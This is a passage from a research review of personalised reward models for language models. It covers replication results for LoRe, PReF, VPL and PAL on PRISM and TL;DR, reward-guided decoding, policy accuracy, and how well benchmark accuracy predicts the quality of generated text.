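The direct test is to train models on different numbers of people, such as 40, 160 and 640, and compare their accuracy curves on new people. Barreto and colleagues did this with synthetic people.

None of the PRISM and TL;DR experiments described above tested how the number of real earlier people affects results. Bose, Cai and Lee and their colleagues each used 20 earlier workers on TL;DR and 623 to 644 earlier people on PRISM. Cai and colleagues varied the number of users only to count how many parameters each method would need.

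The closest available comparison is between the two TL;DR settings. They had the same number of earlier workers, who gave 100 answers each in one setting and 150 in the other. Newcomers gave 50 each in both.

| Model and paper | 100 answers per earlier person | 150 answers per earlier person | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, Bose and colleagues | 66.2% | 66.7% | +0.5 |
| LoRe, Cai and colleagues | 68.6% | 68.8% | +0.2 |
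| LoRe, Lee and colleagues | 61.0% | 61.0% | 0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 69.8% | +0.2 |
| Global, Bose and colleagues | 60.0% | 64.3% | +4.3 |
| Global, Cai and colleagues | 67.8% | 68.2% | +0.4 |
| Global, Lee and colleagues | 59.0% | 60.4% | +1.4 |

Collecting 50% more answers from the earlier workers barely improved the personalised models. One explanation is that the models' shared functions were already good enough, and most of the remaining error came from the newcomers' own weights. Another is that 20 people are too few to reveal how tastes vary, however many questions each of them answers. Adding people would help in the second case but not in the first, so this comparison can't replace the direct test.

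PRISM has enough people for that test, but the effect would be hard to detect. In the two later papers, the best personalised model beat the global one for new people by only 1.0 and 1.4 points, and the difference between using 160 and 640 earlier people would probably be smaller. If two models disagree on a fifth of the roughly 2,600 test answers in Bose and colleagues' split, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 0.9 points. Detecting a difference of half a point would take at least 32,000 test answers, or 1,600 new people answering 20 test questions each.

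## Do the gains survive re-testing, and do they reach the text a system writes?

LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM disappeared when Cai and colleagues and Lee and colleagues re-ran it, but each team was comparing LoRe with a new method of its own. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) set out to test the published methods themselves in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*. Users see only the replies, not the reward model's scores, so Rezk and colleagues also checked whether a more accurate reward model leads to better text, which tests on pairs don't measure.

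### A third re-run

They trained LoRe, PAL, PReF and VPL on one group's answers and adapted them to another group. They also included global reward models and MPU, a simple method that gives each person a separate small neural network. They created the third dataset, Pref-LaMP.

| Dataset | Earlier people | Answers from each | New people | Answers from each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 10 | 2,097 | 31 | 100 |
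| PRISM | 1,232 | 22 | 139 | 14.5 |
| Pref-LaMP | 485 | 49 | 126 | 49 |

On PRISM, the global model predicted new people's choices better than every personalised method. In the main results, it scored 77.9%, compared with 74.3% for PReF and about 66% for LoRe. But these scores use only one test answer from each of the 139 people, because a later part of the experiment was expensive to run. The global model's score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, and its lead over PReF is five answers.

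On the full test set, the global model scored 64.5% and the best personalised method 62.7%. The global model's 13-point drop from the small sample is too large to be chance, so that sample was probably unrepresentative as well as noisy. The 1.8-point gap on the full set is a better guide than the small sample's result, and it fits with the other two re-runs, in which LoRe also fell slightly behind the global model.

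On TL;DR, LoRe (82.6%), PAL (87.0%) and MPU (76.8%) beat the global model (73.7%), but VPL and PReF did not. However, this appears to be the version of TL;DR in which summary length decides every choice. Rezk and colleagues call the preferences binary, and they split the workers into groups of 10 and 31, as Chen and colleagues did with that version. A second global model, which averages its reward over all the words in a summary, scored only 38.7%. That would be very odd if workers mostly agreed, but it can easily happen if the new workers tend to want the opposite length from the earlier ones. The result shows that LoRe and PAL can detect one large, simple difference between people, but it doesn't confirm LoRe's original gain on TL;DR, which Bose and colleagues measured on the workers' real choices.

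### Why the results differ from the original papers

Rezk and colleagues report that LoRe's published code does not reproduce its PRISM result, and they attribute the discrepancy to a problem in how the data were prepared. The original paper reported 71.0%, but the released code scored 55.55%. Rezk and colleagues' own version of LoRe's set-up, with fixed descriptions of the replies, scored 55.59%, so they had apparently copied the method correctly.

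PReF's earlier success on "PRISM" came from simulated answers. The method finds patterns of agreement between people in a table with a row for each pair of replies and a column for each person. Real PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so hardly any two people judged the same pair. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o-mini play the participants, with 50 simulated people judging each of 1,809 pairs. These 90,450 answers overlap far more than the 27,000 or so real ones that Rezk and colleagues used. PAL's and VPL's inventors had tested them on other datasets and never claimed a gain on PRISM.

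The re-run also has weaknesses. Rezk and colleagues changed PReF so that it could score a single reply instead of a pair, which required changing how its training starts. Bose and colleagues had built LoRe on an existing reward model, but the re-run trained a language model with 0.5 billion parameters from scratch. The global model was also trained without an existing reward model, so the comparison is still fair, but it may not hold for larger models. For PRISM, Rezk and colleagues kept most of the training settings from TL;DR, which had only ten earlier people. This could hurt the personalised methods more than the global model, because they have more settings to tune.

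These objections matter less because three teams have now found no gain for LoRe on PRISM. This test did not include the newer methods, Meta Reward Modeling and VRF, so their small gains on PRISM have not yet been independently checked.

### Turning scores into text

A company could train a separate language model for each user, but Rezk and colleagues argue that this would cost too much with many users. They use *reward-guided decoding* instead, in which everybody shares one language model and the person's reward model influences its choice of words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step:

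1. The language model proposes its most probable next tokens.
2. The reward model scores the text so far with each of these tokens added.
3. The decoder multiplies the reward by a fixed weight, adds the logarithm of the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest total.

Suppose the language model gives "Certainly" a probability of 0.5 and "Briefly" 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0.1 and 0.8 for a person who likes short replies. Each word's total is the natural log of its probability plus its reward score times a weight. With a weight of 1, the totals are −0.59 and −0.81, so the reply starts with "Certainly". With a weight of 2, they are −0.49 and −0.01, so it starts with "Briefly". Too small a weight leaves the reply unpersonalised, and too large a weight can produce bad English.

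The reward model was trained on finished replies but now scores partial ones, which it may do badly. Its score is also combined with the language model's own score, which may be higher for a different reply. Rezk and colleagues therefore defined *policy accuracy*, the share of test pairs in which the combined score is higher for the reply the person chose. If the reward is 0.3 higher for the chosen reply but the language model's score is 0.5 higher for the other, the pair counts as correct under ordinary accuracy, which uses only the reward, but as wrong under policy accuracy when the two scores are weighted equally.

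The next table compares the two measures on TL;DR, using a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. GenARM is a reward model designed to score individual tokens, and MPU-Avg is a variant of MPU.

| Method | Reward accuracy | Policy accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 87.0% | cannot guide decoding |
| LoRe | 82.6% | 81.0% |
| MPU-Avg | 77.8% | 52.9% |
| MPU | 76.8% | 55.1% |
| Global | 73.7% | 60.3% |
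| VPL | 68.7% | 60.7% |
| PReF | 65.3% | 49.7% |
| GenARM | 53.7% | 62.6% |
| Global, averaged over words | 38.7% | 62.5% |
| Language model alone | – | 64.6% |

LoRe kept almost all of its accuracy. Every other reward model made the combined score worse than the language model on its own.

Rezk and colleagues summarise the relation with Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order oppositely. On TL;DR, τ was 0.31 with the smallest language model and 0.08 and 0.09 with the larger ones. A τ of 0.08 means that the two measures order 54% of pairs of methods the same way. With only eight methods, τ would have a standard deviation of about 0.29 by chance alone, so these values don't establish a relation, but they don't rule out a moderate one. The result depends heavily on LoRe, without which the table's two columns agree on only 5 of the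 21 remaining comparisons.

On PRISM, τ was between 0.17 and 0.29. VPL had the highest policy accuracy, up to 66.4% compared with the global model's 64.5%, although its reward accuracy was almost ten points lower. Rezk and colleagues stress this result, but the difference in policy accuracy is smaller than the scores' standard error of about 4 points, and the global model was slightly ahead with the largest language model.

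### Comparing the output with what people wrote

Policy accuracy is still measured on existing replies. To test newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP from the abstracts and titles of research papers. The preferred title for each abstract is the author's own, and the rejected one comes from a similar paper by someone else. A model can often choose correctly by checking which title fits the abstract, without knowing about the author. This probably explains why the global model got 85% of pairs right. LoRe got 66% and VPL 44%, but a LoRe variant that alternates between fitting the shared functions and fitting the weights matched the global model.

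The pairs are thus a weak test of personalisation, but the authors' titles can also be used to test the writing directly. A language model writes a title for a new abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words that title shares with the real one. If both titles have five words and share three, the score is 60 out of 100.

| Size of language model (parameters) | No guidance | Guided by LoRe | Guided by global model | Random examples in prompt | Retrieved examples in prompt |
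|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.3 | 41.4 | 41.4 | 38.2 | 40.0 |
| 1.5 billion | 43.8 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 43.1 | 44.0 |
| 3 billion | 44.9 | 45.1 | 45.1 | 45.6 | 46.8 |
| 7 billion | 45.5 | 46.0 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 48.9 |

LoRe and the global model differ by almost 20 points in reward accuracy, but the titles written with their guidance score within 0.03 points of each other at every model size. Rezk and colleagues conclude that accuracy on pairs is unrelated to the quality of the text. A simpler explanation is that the reward hardly changed the titles. Rezk and colleagues chose the reward's weight partly to keep ROUGE-1 and fluency high, and a weight close to zero would produce similar titles whichever reward model was used. When a reward model clearly did change the text, it made the text worse. The global model that averages over words had the highest policy accuracy of any reward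 model on Pref-LaMP (78% with the largest language model), but its titles scored only 38.9, well below those written with no guidance. Rezk and colleagues suggest that a single badly scored token can make the rest of the text worse.

Across methods, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) with ROUGE-1 ranged from −0.15 to −0.11 for reward accuracy and from −0.16 to −0.02 for policy accuracy. Many methods were nearly tied on ROUGE-1, so their order is mostly noise, and these figures show only that neither accuracy measure was useful for choosing a method here.

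### When a reward model marks its own work

A common way to evaluate personalised text is to count how often the reward model scores it above ordinary, unguided text. This is circular, because the decoder chose the words to score well under that same reward model. On Pref-LaMP with the largest language model, GenARM scored the titles it had guided above unguided ones 99.8% of the time, although the guided titles matched the authors' titles slightly less well. The global model scored its own titles higher 99.9% of the time and LoRe did so 73.7% of the time, even though their titles were equally close to the authors' titles.

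Other language models can act as judges instead. *P-GenRM* trained a chatbot with its rewards and had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. This avoids the circularity, but the judges still have to guess what the person would like. *Test-Time Personalization* (Zhang and He, 2026) found that a general-purpose language model given a description of the user did no better than chance at recognising that user's style.

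### Examples in the prompt

The best titles came from a method with no reward model. Rezk and colleagues put other abstracts and their titles in the prompt as examples, then asked the language model to write a title for a new abstract. For the 7-billion-parameter model, random examples raised ROUGE-1 by 2.0 points over no examples, and retrieving examples whose abstracts resembled the new one added another 1.5. The score kept rising as the prompt grew to five examples, and the larger models' scores showed no sign of levelling off. The smallest model did slightly worse with examples than without them.

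Prompts failed in Barreto and colleagues' test, where the prompts contained pairs of replies and the model had to predict a choice. Writing titles is easier because the examples are the same kind of text the model has to produce, so it can imitate them without working out what the person values. Some of the gain may also come from learning how titles in a field usually look. Replacing a person's examples with a stranger's from the same field would show how much of the gain is personal.

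The method also needs suitable existing text, such as a researcher's list of published titles. A new chatbot user has not written a set of ideal replies, so answering questions may still be the easier way for them to provide information.

### Does accuracy predict better text after all?

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. Their benchmark contains 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of points that the person wanted an answer to cover. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covers these points and one that avoids them. One student was bored with their PhD and asked whether to tell their supervisor. The preferred answer recommends talking openly with the supervisor, and the rejected one is mainly about changing the research.

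Human annotators rated the preferred answers about 4.9 out of 5 for covering the person's points and the rejected ones about 1.5. They also rated the preferred answers somewhat more helpful overall, at about 4.9 against 4.4. This may partly explain why reward models can still do well without information about the asker, with a top score of 75.9% in one subject area. Gemini 3 Flash was 98–99% accurate when given the list of points.

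Ma and colleagues tested whether accuracy on the benchmark predicts better text by using each of six general-purpose reward models in two ways. In the first, a language model with 0.5 billion parameters wrote 16 answers and the reward model picked one. In the second, they trained the language model with reinforcement learning to increase its rewards. A larger language model then scored the answers by how well they covered the asker's points. Without a reward model, the average score was 0.136.

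| Reward model | Accuracy on the benchmark | Score, best of 16 | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2, 7 billion | 70.9% | 0.226 | 0.333 |
| Skywork, 8 billion | 68.5% | 0.187 | 0.142 |
| Skywork, 1 billion | 66.9% | 0.190 | 0.165 |
| Skywork, 3 billion | 66.8% | 0.190 | 0.093 |
| InternLM2, 20 billion | 65.9% | 0.179 | 0.077 |
| InternLM2, 1.8 billion | 54.4% | 0.219 | 0.329 |

The benchmark ranked the best reward model first but the second-best last. The rank correlation was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training, compared with 0.03 to 0.14 for two older benchmarks made from Chatbot Arena and PRISM. These correlations are computed from six models, and a random ordering of six would reach 0.37 about a quarter of the time, though Ma and colleagues describe the correlation as strong and point out that each accuracy is measured on about a thousand pairs. The new benchmark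 also had an advantage over the older ones, because the same lists of points determined both its correct answers and the final scores.

This evidence doesn't contradict the findings of Rezk and colleagues, because the two studies compared different things. None of the six reward models in the table had information about the person, so the ranking shows which of them best recognises a generally thorough answer. The benchmark also included PAL and VPL, but it had only one question per person, so they had no support set and had to infer the person's tastes from earlier posts. PAL scored close to 50%.

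### Choosing among finished replies

Picking the best of several finished replies avoids having to score fragments. Rezk and colleagues rejected this approach as too slow, but later studies show how much it could improve quality. If a perfect judge picked from N replies, the expected quality of the chosen reply would grow roughly with √(ln N). Zhang and He show that picking with a reward model achieves a fraction of this gain approximately equal to the correlation between the model's scores and true quality, so a correlation of 0.2 gives about a fifth of the gain. If the correlation is negative, generating more replies makes the result worse.

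They tested this on five writing tasks, including the paper titles behind Pref-LaMP, with 30 candidates for each request. They again measured quality by overlap with what the person had written. On paper titles, a global reward model did no better than chance at picking candidates, and for 46% of abstracts it tended to score the worse candidates higher. A model trained on pairs with obvious differences can be accurate and still fail here, because the candidates all share a writer and a topic.

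Training an ordinary reward model for each person did not solve the problem. Zhang and He's version also learns how uncertain each prediction is, and gives less weight in training to examples it can't predict. It closed 51% to 84% of the gap between a random pick and a perfect one. Their main comparison doesn't include a global model trained this way, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from personalization. For each task, they used the 20 or 30 people with the longest histories, and they say their method does not cover newcomers.

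Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, ran a larger version of this test, with 64 candidates and nine datasets. The best general-purpose reward model achieved at most 23% of the possible gain, and less than 12% on eight of the datasets. They also trained a small ranking model, with 2.8 million parameters, that uses the language model's internal representations of the request, the person's history and a candidate to predict the candidate's overlap with a reference text. This ranker beat the general-purpose models on all nine datasets. Using it to guide each token was usually no better than using it to pick from two to four candidates, which supports the idea that much of the problem in Rezk and colleagues' experiment came from the decoding.

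Ma, Zhang and Zhao also re-ran the personalised methods on three datasets of product and business recommendations. They built preference pairs from up to eight of each person's earlier reviews, treating the candidate closer to the person's text as the chosen one. The table shows ROUGE-L, which counts words shared in the same order, on a scale of 0 to 100. SynthesizeMe, which asks a language model to judge on the person's behalf, picked almost at random, so its scores are a rough baseline.

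| Method | Amazon | Yelp | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPO | 26.9 | 19.6 | 17.4 |
| Small ranker (no pairs from the person) | 26.4 | 19.1 | 16.9 |
| VPL | 26.3 | 19.2 | 17.0 |
| PAL | 26.0 | 19.0 | 16.1 |
| PReF | 26.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |
| LoRe | 25.0 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
| SynthesizeMe | 19.6 | 16.9 | 13.8 |

All the trained methods picked better text than SynthesizeMe. But when the experimenters gave each person another person's weights or examples, the scores changed by at most 0.08 points. LoRe's 5.4-point lead over SynthesizeMe on Amazon therefore comes almost entirely from the part it shares across people, and each person's own pairs added almost nothing.

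Ma, Zhang and Zhao attribute this to the language model's prompt, which already contained a summary of the person, so all 64 candidates were personalised before the reward model chose among them. This is plausible and agrees with Rezk and colleagues' finding that information in the prompt is more useful than a reward model. But the preference pairs came from word overlap rather than real choices, and eight reviews may be too few to learn from.

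Scores did tend to be higher for people with more history. In rewriting tweets, the score was 41.0 for people with fewer than ten past tweets and 44.6 for those with 50 to 99. For paper titles, it was 36.9 for people with 25 to 49 past papers and 41.0 for those with at least 100. Long-form answers to questions showed no clear trend, and for news headlines the score fell among the people with the longest histories. Every prompt contained only three retrieved examples, so a long history may help by making a close match more likely. But these comparisons are between different people, and those who write more may simply be easier to imitate.

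Word overlap is a crude measure of what people want, since a title can suit its author and still share few words with the one they published. In three of the nine datasets, those from Personalized RewardBench, the reference texts were written by Gemini rather than by the person. None of these studies asked the people whose preferences were being modelled which text they preferred. People did prefer the personalised replies in the PReF and FSPO experiments, so personalisation can improve the text a system writes. But those experiments compared personalised replies with unpersonalised ones. Nobody has yet asked people to compare them with replies from an ordinary model that had a few of their own examples in its prompt.
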